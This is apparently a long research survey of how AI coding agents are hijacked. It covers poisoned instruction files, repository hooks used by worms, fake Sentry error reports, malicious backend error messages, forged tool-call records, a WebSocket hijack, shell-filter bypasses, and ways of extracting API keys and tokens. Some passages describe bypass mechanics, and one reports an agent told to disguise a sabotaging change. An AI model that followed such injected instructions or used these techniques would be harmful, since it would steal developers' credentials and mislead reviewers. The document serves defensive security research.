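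| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, which succeeded against the other seven models. Newer models aren't always safer, since those seven included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study.

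The best evidence that the file itself makes the difference comes from matched tests, in which the researchers delivered the same attack through the file and through the pull request text. Among the seven vulnerable models, the attack worked only through the file in 10 of 14 comparisons and worked both ways in the other four.

One of these comparisons involved the key that Gemini CLI uses to reach Google's model. The harness removes this key from the commands it starts, but a command can still recover it from the harness's process. All three Gemini models refused to recover the key when the request came in a pull request description, but did so in every run when it came in GEMINI.md.

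The wording of the attacks doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the Claude attacks ten times each, then tested the rewrites on Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the pull request text.

The table leaves out all or part of two scenarios that used ordinary text. In one, an outsider's issue led Cline, running on GPT-4o mini, to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. The other, "denial of wallet", is meant to run up the project's model bill with a very long pull request description that leads the agent to write a very long answer. It worked on agents from all four providers. The researchers put the cost at $1.11 per pull request with Opus 4.7, so an attacker would need many pull requests to do much financial harm.

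### Results on GitLab and Hugging Face

The attack should also work outside GitHub, because it only requires a pipeline to put the attacker's file where the agent will load it. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both attacks, delivered through CLAUDE.md, succeeded in all five runs on each site.

The same attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab when placed in the text of a pull request. On Hugging Face, the credential theft worked in all five runs and the altered review in one of five. The researchers suspect their Hugging Face agent gave pull request text the same authority as the instruction file, but they didn't examine the agent to confirm this.

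The researchers wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results provide little evidence about those companies' own AI products. The results do show that the weakness isn't confined to GitHub Actions.

### What simulated tests miss

Running live workflows is slow, so researchers often use simulators, which give the model imitation tools and record what it tries to do. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) with GitInject on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In live workflows, the attack worked in 14 of the 69 combinations.

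AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked and wrongly predicted that eight others would succeed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. Their predictions still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo's did (79.7% versus 73.9%), because most of the attacks failed and a simulator that always predicts failure would usually be right.

The simulators missed these attacks because they don't reproduce what is on a real runner. GitHub's standard download step, for example, saves the GITHUB_TOKEN in a settings file by default, so a hijacked agent that reads the file gets a working token. A simulator doesn't have this file, so the same command returns nothing and the attack appears to fail.

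Simulators can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. In one live experiment, the researchers put instructions in the error message of a failing test. In all five attempts from the repository owner's account, Claude followed the instructions and moved a release label to unreviewed code. From a fork, the agent never ran because GitHub didn't supply the information the workflow needed to start. A simulator that didn't reproduce GitHub's rules would have wrongly shown a serious flaw that outsiders could exploit.

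The simulators weren't designed for CI pipelines, so a low attack rate in one isn't good evidence that an agent is safe on a runner, where there may be more to steal.

### How far the GitInject results go

With only five runs, the paper's 95% intervals allow a true success rate as low as 56.6% for an attack that worked every time and as high as 43.4% for one that failed every time. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between instruction files and pull request text is probably real. The clean results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are much weaker evidence, because an attack that works one time in three could easily fail five times in a row.

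The tests also left out some obstacles a stranger would face. The researchers ran the Claude and Codex reviewers with the `pull_request` trigger, which normally withholds the model provider's key from a fork. The Claude Code Action also runs by default only for people with write access. A stranger would therefore need a project that had relaxed these protections, or a maintainer who ran the agent on the stranger's pull request. Someone who can already push a branch to the repository faces fewer obstacles.

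The researchers reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing, so some may no longer work. New attacks may appear because the agents keep gaining ways to read guidance from a repository. For example, Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, which GitInject didn't test. The study also predates or leaves out newer models such as Opus 5.5. These models do better on tests of injected text, but those tests don't measure how they treat a malicious instruction file.

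### When a dependency writes the file

An instruction file can also change while the agent is working. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on Codex through a dependency, which is outside code that a project uses. The company's researchers wrote a malicious dependency, added it to a small program that printed a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting.

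When the build step ran the package, the package checked for a setting that exists only in Codex's environment. If it found the setting, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file. On an ordinary developer's computer, it did nothing suspicious.

Codex read the new file and followed its instructions, which were to ignore the change the developer had requested, add a five-minute delay to the program and describe the work as if it were that change. Codex also left a comment in the code asking any AI tool that summarised the pull request not to mention the delay.

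OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This is a fair answer about access, because a malicious package already runs inside the project and could have caused the delay itself. NVIDIA agrees that the attacker needs this access first.

The file mainly helps disguise the attack, because the harmful change appears as the agent's own work, with a description that matches the developer's request. The file could also remain in the project after someone discovers and removes the package. Both effects could make the damage harder to find, though neither makes the original compromise easier.

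### Hooks run without the model's consent

All the attacks so far depend on the model following the instructions in the file, but attacks through hooks don't. According to Tenable, developers use hooks to set up a project, load credentials or check that they have the right versions of their tools. Teams often store hooks in the repository to give everyone the same setup, so anyone who can change the repository can change the hooks.

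*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) explains how an attacker can hijack Claude Code through a session-start hook. The hook runs whenever a developer starts or resumes a session, and it has the same access as the developer's account. Claude Code can ask for permission before the model uses a tool, but this check doesn't apply to the hook. The harness also adds the hook's output to the model's prompt, so an attacker could use it to inject instructions. This is less reliable, because the model may recognise the injection and report it.

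The Miasma worm's June attack on Ionut-Cristian Florescu's repositories shows how an attacker can target several tools at once. According to SafeDep, each malicious commit changed six files. One contained the malware, and the other five were meant to start it.

| Tool | What starts the malware | Does the model have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook at the start of a session | No |
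| Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of a session | No |
| VS Code, a code editor | A task that runs when someone opens the folder | No |
| Cursor | A rule that directs the agent to run the malware as part of setup | Yes |
| npm | The project's test command | No |

Downloading one of these repositories was safe, but opening it in any of the first three tools could run the malware. The test command also put CI runners at risk, even in projects that didn't use a coding agent.

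### How the worms used hooks to come back

Mini Shai-Hulud had used the same method in April, adding hooks for Claude Code and VS Code to the projects it could reach. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that these hooks reran the credential-stealing program and searched the computer for more projects to infect. Beardslee (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic*, found that they restarted the malware every time the developer launched either tool.

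This makes the infection hard to remove. A developer who uninstalls the npm package that brought the worm still has the hooks, and the malware returns the next time they open the project. If they have pushed the infected files to GitHub, or the worm has done so with their token, the malware can also spread to colleagues who never installed the package.

OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* traces the VS Code part of this technique to earlier campaigns linked to North Korea, which had used it since late 2025 and appeared in more than 1,900 public repositories. Mini Shai-Hulud added the hook for Claude Code, and Miasma extended the idea to Gemini CLI and Cursor. Fogel found that a later version of the worm, Hades, looked for the files of 14 AI tools. The worm also reached 73 Microsoft repositories.

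### What a trust prompt covers

Code editors and agents guard against this kind of attack by asking whether the developer trusts a folder before running anything in it. VS Code, for example, doesn't run automatic tasks in a folder the developer hasn't trusted. Fogel points out that developers tend to accept by reflex when the project belongs to their own company. A worm that has stolen a colleague's token can push files to that project, even if the developer is right to trust the colleague.

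A developer's decision to trust a folder also lasts longer than they might expect. The security firm Immersive Labs reported to Anthropic that Claude Code could run malicious settings from a pull request if the developer had already trusted the folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic's reply that this was "working as designed". In Anthropic's view, trusting a folder also covers any branch the developer later downloads into it, as it does in VS Code.

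Under the current rule, a maintainer who trusted the calendar library's folder a year ago could download a stranger's pull request, start Claude Code to look at it, and run the stranger's hook without seeing another prompt. Prompting again for every branch would be tiresome, though, and developers would probably stop reading the prompts.

Liu and colleagues cite two flaws, one in Claude Code and one in Copilot, that let an attacker run commands before the prompt appeared. Fogel says teams routinely turn these prompts off on CI runners because no one is there to answer them.

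OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found five infected repositories still online five days after the August wave began, all with malicious settings for Claude Code and VS Code. One belonged to a tool listed in the official registry of MCP servers. The package that the registry linked to was clean, so a scan of it would have found nothing. The malware was in the settings files of the tool's source repository, where a cautious developer might have gone to read the code before installing the tool.

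## Taking over a running agent through its tools and connections

A running agent depends on its tools' output, the record of its earlier steps, and the connection that carries its user's instructions. An attacker who can write to any of these may be able to take over the agent, even if a maintainer checked that every settings file was clean before starting it.

Tool outputs and the record of earlier steps reach the model as text in its prompt, so an attacker who fakes either still has to mislead the model. An attacker who can send messages over the user's connection has an easier task, because the harness passes those messages to the model as the user's requests.

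### How outside services reach the prompt

Developers connect an outside service through MCP by adding an MCP server, a program that gives the harness a list of its tools and a description of each. When the model requests a tool, the server queries the service and returns the result, which the harness adds to the model's prompt.

SANDWORM_MODE used a malicious fake MCP server, but a genuine server can also deliver an attack because the service behind it may store text from strangers. A developer who approves the server has not approved that text.

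### Fake error reports

Suppose the calendar library's maintainers run a demonstration website and use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The site's code contains a key that lets each visitor's browser report a crash. The key can send reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Anyone can copy the key and report a crash that never happened.

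Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) turns this into an attack that the firm calls "agentjacking":

1. The attacker copies the key and sends Sentry a false error report.
2. The report includes a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, which recommends running a certain npm package.
3. A developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
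4. The agent downloads and runs the package with the developer's privileges.

Tenet's tests used its own package, whose only purpose was to confirm that the attack worked. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the package, including one at a company worth about $250 billion. If that count is right, the attack works on agents that companies have set up for their own use.

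Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that could be used to submit a false report, but that doesn't show how many of them let an agent read their Sentry errors. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a success rate of 85% across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, without giving the number of attempts. The 85% can't be the share of exposed organisations whose agents ran the package, since 100 organisations would be only about 4% of 2,388.

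Accounts also differ on whether the tests exposed any credentials. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Agentjacking* that they did so at more than 100 organisations. Hackread says only that a malicious package could have stolen credentials, which fits Tenet Security's own summary better.

The result for Codex probably depended on its settings. According to Vaughan, Codex's default sandbox blocks network access while commands run. The agent therefore could not download the package or send anything out unless the developer had loosened the sandbox or approved an exception. Instructions to the model were less useful. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

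Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string from the attack, which an attacker could presumably avoid by changing the wording. Sentry's position is reasonable, because its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers. Vaughan suggests hiding the key by sending reports through the website's own server, but that server would also have to accept reports from strangers. TechSpective (2026) says Cloudflare and Datadog use similar public keys, though the tests it describes went through Sentry.

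### Instructions from a live service

Sentry only stores the attacker's text, but a service the attacker controls can respond to what the agent does. *CARI* (cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection) studies this case (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

The threat model involves two developers who work on different parts of one system. The first controls the backend, which stores data and answers requests. The second uses an agent to work on an app that calls the backend. The attacker is the first developer, or someone who has broken into the backend. The attacker has no access to the second developer's files, prompt or tools, but can change the backend's error messages. When the agent tests the app, the backend returns an error with instructions for a supposed fix, and the agent follows them on the second developer's machine.

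This resembles 0DIN's planned setup error, except that the attacker no longer has to get a developer to download a prepared repository, because the agent needs to contact the compromised service to do its ordinary work.

Fu and colleagues built a small to-do app in four programming languages and ran ten attacks on five models, 15 times for each combination. Running in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). On the Python version of the app, the attacks' average success rate was lower against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini (61.3%) and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.7%).

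Those averages combine very different actions. Both products revealed the machine's network address every time, a fairly minor leak. Codex sent a planted API key to the attacker's address in 86.7% of runs, and Claude Code did so in 53.3%. Neither ever loosened a file's permissions or gave the attacker a way to log in to the machine.

The products resisted partly because they rejected suspicious phrasing, not the action itself. When the researchers replaced explicit commands with vaguer language about diagnosis and repair, those last two attacks worked in 33.3% to 46.7% of runs.

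The paper's most useful experiment compares a live response with text placed beforehand. The researchers put identical malicious text in three places and told the agent to look there, so that the model always received it. Each figure below combines three attacks.

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A document about debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
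| The service's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ignores a planted document may still obey the same words in an error message. Part of the difference may be that the text looks more natural in an error message than in a document. But an attacker would also choose text that suits an error message, so the high rates are the ones that matter for a compromised service.

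A live service can also repeat or adapt its instructions. In one attack, the backend kept returning the same error and sent instructions to continue until the agent's hundredth attempt. Successful attacks used about 12 million tokens on average, compared with 6,000 for the normal task, partly because the harness had no step limit. In another attack, the backend requested credentials only after the agent had collected details of the local network. All 45 runs of this attack, across three models, reached the final stage.

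The researchers also had a hijacked agent copy the instruction into a new test file, where a fresh agent found it and did the same. This continued through all five agents they tried.

A general warning in the prompt about unsafe tool output did little to stop the attacks, which still worked in 94.7% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but it also stopped much legitimate work. With the list, Sonnet completed only 60.7% of the matching harmless tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%.

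Fu and colleagues don't claim that their success rates would hold in production. The app was tiny, nobody was there to approve commands, and both product tests used models that their vendors have since replaced with stronger ones. The attacker also needs to control a service that the victim's work depends on, which is much harder than posting an issue.

### A forged record of a review

The Sentry and backend attacks both give the agent instructions, and vendors train models to be wary of instructions in tool output. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from July that gives the model false facts instead.

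When an agent fetches the comments on an issue, GitHub supplies each commenter's name, and the commenter supplies the text. Punctuation or tags mark where one comment ends and the next begins. An ordinary program follows these marks exactly, but a model infers the structure from how the text looks. A stranger can therefore write one comment that looks to the model like two, the second from a maintainer.

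Choi and colleagues distinguish agent data injection from ordinary injection more formally. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that trusted software supplies, *U* the data that strangers can write, and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. In an ordinary injection, the model responds roughly as if it had received (*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*). In agent data injection, it responds as if it had received (*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*). The agent still does what its user asked, but it relies on information the attacker supplied.

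The researchers used this method to get an agent to merge code that it had never examined:

1. The attacker opens a pull request containing malicious code. Its description imitates the record of a tool call that fetched the changes and found a harmless edit.
2. A developer asks the agent to review the pull request and merge it if it looks good.
3. The agent fetches the description, and the model treats the forged record as a step it has already taken.
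4. The model approves the harmless edit and requests a merge. The harness merges the malicious code.

In the Claude Code demonstration, the forged record showed a small improvement to a login page, hiding passwords as people typed them. The real commit added a script to the same page. The attack also worked on Codex and Gemini CLI. To imitate their records, the researchers first had to jailbreak the models into revealing the hidden markers that surround a tool call. An attacker would have to do this again if the markers changed.

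At the time, all three agents asked by default before running such a command. Claude Code's question included the pull request's number but no information about its contents. A developer could have caught the attack by reading the changes on GitHub, but that would have meant doing the review they had asked the agent to do.

A second attack used the forged maintainer comment to make the same three agents install a malicious package. Claude Code's request for approval repeated the false attribution, describing the package as the maintainer's suggestion. GitHub had recorded the comment's real author, so a harness that filtered comments by author before passing them to the model would have removed the forgery along with the stranger's comment.

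The paper gives no success rate for these live attacks on coding agents, only figures from separate tests. In one, the researchers asked six models simple questions about data from services such as GitHub and email, including who had written the first comment. The models returned the attacker's false value between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. Dollar signs in place of quotation marks still fooled GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases, so the forged punctuation didn't have to be correct.

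The other test ran 108 data injections against an agent using GPT-5.2. Without added defences, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of ordinary injected instructions. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions detected none of the 108. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request allowed 94 of them, probably because the actions usually did match.

Defences that restricted how the agent could use data worked better, though the only complete one made the agent much less useful.

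| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields, which a stranger can't predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which enforces rules about permitted tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, which tracks where data came from and limits its use | 0% | 36.5% |

The random codes are easy to add, but they protect only data with named fields, not free text such as Markdown. These results also come from a modified version of AgentDojo, the simulator that missed most of the successful attacks in GitInject's comparison. Its tasks involve email, chat, banking and travel, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a coding agent would merge a malicious pull request. The results are better evidence that a model can resist injected instructions and still accept forged data.

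OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. The paper doesn't say that any of them had fixed the problem.

### Speaking to the agent as its user

An attacker doesn't need to disguise text if the harness accepts commands from anyone who connects to it. Some harnesses run a small server on the developer's computer so that a browser page or an editor can communicate with the agent. The server listens on a local port, a numbered connection point that other computers normally can't reach.

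That doesn't keep out websites, because their code runs in a browser on the same computer. Browsers usually stop one site from reading another's data. But as Oasis Security's *Cline Kanban WebSocket Hijack* explains, they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, connections that stay open so both sides can send messages. So the server has to check which site opened the connection, or require a secret that other sites don't have.

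The server for Cline's Kanban feature, a browser-based board for managing the agent's tasks, did neither. In *Cross the Cline*, Layani (2026) disclosed on 7 May that any website a developer visited while Cline was running could connect to the server. According to GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), the site could then read the agent's chat messages and the names of the developer's tasks and folders, stop running tasks, or run commands on the computer by sending its own prompts to a running agent.

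Training a model to distrust tool output offers little protection here, because the attacker's prompt arrives through the same channel as the developer's own requests. The model could still refuse an openly malicious request, but an attacker who has read the chat could word the request to fit the current task.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.7 out of 10. BeyondMachines' *Critical WebSocket Hijack Flaw in Cline Kanban AI Agent* advises updating the Kanban package to version 0.1.66 or later and turning off the setting that lets the agent run shell commands without approval. The update matters more because an attacker who can send input to the agent's terminal might also be able to answer its approval prompts.

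Developers who relied on the OSV vulnerability database could have missed the fix. Its entry *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) says that no patch was public when the entry appeared on 1 June. It also lists the affected versions as 2.13.0 and earlier, which doesn't match the Kanban package's numbering and probably refers to Cline itself.

In TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani says the attack combines techniques that are years old, but the program at the other end can now do more. The same applies to any harness that lets a developer control a session remotely from a phone or another computer. If such a link accepted commands without checking who sent them, an attacker could reach the agent without waiting for the developer to visit a malicious website.

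## What code execution and credentials a hijacked agent gives

An attacker who hijacks an agent controls, at most, the requests the model sends to the harness. The damage depends on which requests the harness runs as commands and which files, keys and networks those commands can reach.

### Three routes to running code

An attacker can run code most directly through the agent's shell, the program that runs typed commands. Most coding agents have one because they need it to build and test software. If nobody has to approve each command, a command from an injected instruction runs as soon as the model requests it. Backslash Security demonstrated this on a local machine with Codex's exec mode, which is meant for unattended pipelines. Codex followed an AGENTS.md file that told it to run a command before its real task, and the command stole credentials.

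Some harnesses let an AI model decide which commands are safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports the objection that an attacker then has to convince only the AI, not a person, that malicious code is safe to run.

The second route is a command that does more than the permission rule was meant to allow. The third is the project's own code, which the agent may run as a test.

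### How a command gets past a filter

Many harnesses check each command against a list of dangerous ones before running it. This often fails because the shell changes the command after the check. It removes quotation marks, fills in variables and replaces some expressions with the output of other commands, so the command that runs can differ from the one the harness checked.

For example, an attacker can put a pair of empty quotation marks inside the name of the delete command. A filter that checks for that name on a blocklist finds no match, but the shell removes the marks and deletes the files. The attacker can also use a program that the blocklist's author didn't think of as destructive, such as a file-search tool with an option to delete whatever it finds.

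These tricks are decades old. In June 2026, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reported that they could exploit ten of the eleven open-source agents tested, in four different ways.

| How the agent guards its shell | Agents | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the raw text with a list of patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Almost every disguised command got through, including 16 of 16 on opencode and 22 of 23 on Goose |
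| Splits the command into parts before comparing | Roo Code, and Cline with an optional filter | 4 of 18 got through on Roo Code and 2 of 13 on Cline, or 8 of 13 if the Cline user had only listed banned commands |
| Asks the user to approve commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Nothing checked the commands once the user turned on automatic approval |
| Runs commands in a container, a disposable environment separate from the rest of the machine | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The container worked, but a documented "local mode" turns it off |

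Only the first two rows describe a filter that failed while switched on, although Adversa calls the vulnerability "universal". A user who reads every command, or keeps the agent in its container, is much less exposed. The attacks also required the model to comply. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Adversa used in its live tests, refused a direct request to delete files but often complied when the same request appeared in a build file or a tool's documentation. A newer model might refuse more of these indirect requests.

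The eleventh agent, Continue, interprets a command much as the shell would before evaluating it, and asks the user when it can't tell what the command will do. Its editor version blocked or asked about all 24 of Adversa's live attacks. In its command-line version with automatic approval, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run because the harness proceeded without asking.

Even the best filter in the survey would lose most of its protection on a CI runner, because nobody is there to approve or reject the commands it flags. The harness could refuse every flagged command instead, but that would also block a lot of ordinary work. Continue, for example, asks for approval of any command that merely refers to the user's home folder through a variable.

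Adversa didn't test closed-source products, but Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026) lists similar flaws in several, including four in Claude Code, four in AWS's Kiro and three in Cursor. The slides also explain a flaw in the open-source Gemini CLI on Windows. Its filter listed every command in a line of PowerShell, the Windows shell, but PowerShell can also start programs through a kind of expression that doesn't count as a command. When a line contained such an expression beside a harmless command, the filter found only the harmless command.

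The harness can also cause this problem by running a command itself. According to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, many agents run Git when they start, to find out which project they are in and what has changed. Manifold Security found that an attacker could use this step, which it calls GitSpawn, to run code with the user's privileges. The attack probably works because Git can start helper programs named in its settings.

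### Code that runs as a test

A filter that parsed every shell command correctly would still miss an attack in the project's own code. Adversa demonstrated this on Plandex with a pull request that changed the project's build file so that the normal test command first deleted the saved AWS credentials. The agent read the build file to learn how the project worked, then asked to run the tests, and the harness ran them without asking for approval.

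The attacker could just as easily have copied the credentials, and could have hidden the change in any file that the tests load. Maintainers could not detect the change from the command, because it is the same one they type every day.

This is a "pwn request", and an agent adds a new way to cause one. The calendar library's maintainers may have intended the workflow only to review pull requests, not to run the proposed code, but an agent with a shell may decide to run the tests anyway, as a careful reviewer would.

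A repository can sometimes also turn off the approval step. Adversa found that a settings file for Aider could turn on automatic testing and set the command to use as the test. Aider would run that command after the developer accepted its first edit.

### What the code can reach

On a developer's machine, the attacker's code can usually read whatever the developer can. Adversa lists SSH keys (which log in to servers), cloud credentials, browser sessions and the keys that sign Git commits. With a signing key, an attacker could forge commits that carry the developer's valid signature. If the laptop is connected to a company network, the code can also try to contact machines that aren't reachable from the public internet.

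A temporary CI runner has no browser sessions or personal files, but its deployment keys, publishing keys and other workflow secrets may be worth more to an attacker. If the workflow can request an OIDC token, the attacker's code may also be able to obtain a cloud role, which is a set of permissions in the project's cloud account. GitHub-hosted runners give each job a fresh machine, which keeps the code away from other jobs. But the steps within a job share that machine, so a program that one step leaves running may be able to read a later step's secrets.

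A self-hosted runner also gives the attacker's code access to the organisation's internal network. If the organisation reuses the machine, the code may find files from earlier jobs or leave something behind for the next job, which could belong to another project.

In a vendor's cloud, what an attacker's code can access depends on where it runs. Inside the environment the vendor prepared for one customer's task, it should have access to that customer's repository and a token with narrow permissions. In the CodeRabbit attack, the code ran outside such an environment.

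### Keys that never enter the prompt

A hijacked model may still have a key to reveal even though maintainers normally keep keys out of the prompt, because the harness needs the model provider's key. The workflow passes this key to the harness in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts.

Each program that the harness starts inherits a copy of these variables unless the harness removes them first. Removing them doesn't affect the harness's own copy. On Linux, which most runners use, the operating system also presents each program's variables as a file that other programs under the same account can often read.

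A hijacked agent may also be able to read the token that GitHub's download step saves on the runner, and some workflows deliberately give the agent a token. For example, the triage workflow that GMO Flatt Security examined in Claude Code's repository put the GITHUB_TOKEN in an environment variable, where GitHub's command-line program reads it.

### Microsoft's test of the Claude Code Action

After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic removed secrets from the environment of the processes that Claude starts. In June 2026, Microsoft described a way to bypass this protection with Claude's file-reading tool.

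The researchers set up a lab workflow that people without write access could start. Allowing this turns on Anthropic's strictest isolation, so the test did not depend on a maintainer having disabled that isolation. Claude's shell commands ran in a sandbox, with the secrets removed from their environment.

The file-reading tool did not start a separate process. It ran inside the harness, outside the sandbox, and the harness still had the secrets. The attack took advantage of this as follows:

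1. Text in an issue or comment asked Claude to carry out a "compliance review".
2. Claude used the file-reading tool to open the file in which Linux presents the harness's environment variables.
3. The file contained the project's Anthropic API key.
4. Claude repeated the key without its opening characters, as the text had asked.

The missing characters mark the value as an Anthropic key. Without them, Claude was less likely to recognise that it was revealing a credential, and GitHub's secret scanner didn't detect the key. The attacker could then add the characters back. Depending on the workflow, the attacker could extract the key through a web request, a comment on the issue or the public log.

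An Anthropic API key lets a thief use Claude at the project's expense, but doesn't give access to the repository. Microsoft says other credentials in the same environment might also have been exposed, which would depend on what the workflow's author had put there.

The researchers first gave an AI model a shell inside the runner, but it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw after giving the model the Action's source code and directing its search themselves.

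Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the tool from reading several sensitive system files. This closed the path Microsoft had used, but it was a narrower fix than running the tool in the same sandbox as the shell, which Microsoft said would have kept the key out of reach.

### Novee's findings in three vendors' agents

Elad Meged of Novee Security found a series of similar flaws and presented them at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports three in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex, all fixed before the presentation.

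Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the flaws affected the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) concludes that any organisation running one of these agents "out of the box" has the same exposure. This conclusion is too broad for the Claude Code Action, which by default runs only for people with write access. The vendors' repositories let strangers' issues reach their agents, and a project that doesn't is harder to attack.

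**Claude Code.** Meged describes how two decisions that each looked reasonable together gave a stranger the data. The harness approved a command because it only read data, then published the command's output by default. According to Anthropic's own analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief, the exposure could include "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets".

Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported, but he kept finding other ways to extract the secrets. He told Help Net Security that the patches helped him, because each one showed what Anthropic now considered safe and unsafe. In the last round, he recovered secrets without writing anything, leaving a log entry, or connecting to an attacker's server.

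That was probably the flaw SC Media describes, in which the agent encoded the stolen data in its requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A rule that approves a whole site offers little protection if anyone can open an account there.

Meged criticises Anthropic for treating each route as a separate problem, in both its fixes and its bounties, though he doesn't consider the fixes careless and notes that the pipeline has dozens of checks. He recommends that the harness check a decision again when something relies on it. For instance, it could approve a command for reading a file, then decide separately whether to post the result in public. This would have stopped the chain he describes, though the second check would still have to recognise a disguised secret.

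**Gemini CLI.** Google's documentation recommended limiting the agent to a short list of tools in workflows that read text from strangers. Gemini CLI did not enforce that list in the mode that approves every tool call automatically. According to Mynavi News, an attacker could run other commands and steal the GitHub token from the parent process, which could have given them control of Gemini CLI's own repository.

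Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and fixed it in version 0.39.1. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Google had warned the change could make some existing workflows fail without an error until their owners updated the list. According to Corgea, Google's packaged workflow step runs the latest version by default, so projects that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves.

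**Codex.** The Codex flaw let injected instructions outlast the run that received them. OpenAI's sandbox protects certain files from changes, but Mynavi News reports that a mistake in the rule for marking files read-only let an attacker rewrite AGENTS.md. The danger arises when several stages of a pipeline share a folder:

1. A stranger's issue hijacks an agent in an early stage that has few permissions.
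2. The agent writes the stranger's instructions into AGENTS.md.
3. A later stage starts Codex in the same folder, perhaps for an unrelated task and with broader permissions.
4. Codex loads the file as the project owner's guidance.

The second agent never reads the issue, so a maintainer who inspected only its task would find nothing wrong. On GitHub's temporary runners, the folder normally disappears when the job ends, so the instructions could reach a separate run only if the project saved the folder or used a self-hosted runner that kept it.

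### What each credential allows

The same hijack can be a nuisance in one project and a disaster in another, depending on the credentials the code finds.

| Credential | What the holder can do | What it doesn't allow | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Download code and read issues, which matters mainly in a private repository | Changing anything, or reading stored secrets | When the job ends, for a GITHUB_TOKEN |
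| Issue-writing token | Post, label and edit issues, including other people's | Changing code | When the job ends, for a GITHUB_TOKEN |
| Code-writing token | Push commits and replace the files in a release | Changing workflow files without a further permission, or pushing to a branch whose rules forbid it | When the job ends for a GITHUB_TOKEN, or after an hour for an installation token |
| Workflow-writing token | Add a workflow that uses the repository's secrets | Reading those secrets directly, or using any that GitHub releases only after a person approves | After an hour for an installation token; a personal access token lasts until its expiry date or until someone revokes it |
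| Package-publishing token | Publish new versions of the packages it covers | Changing the source repository, or replacing a version already on npm or PyPI | On its expiry date, if it has one, or when someone revokes it; after 15 minutes if PyPI issued it in exchange for an OIDC token |
| Cloud role | Whatever the role's rules allow, such as reading a database or deploying a service | Anything outside those rules | After an hour by default on AWS, and 12 hours at most |

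Even a GITHUB_TOKEN that can change code can't change workflow files, whatever settings the maintainers choose, so a thief who wants to plant a workflow needs another credential. Projects that give their agent a personal access token so that its commits start the usual tests may be supplying that credential.

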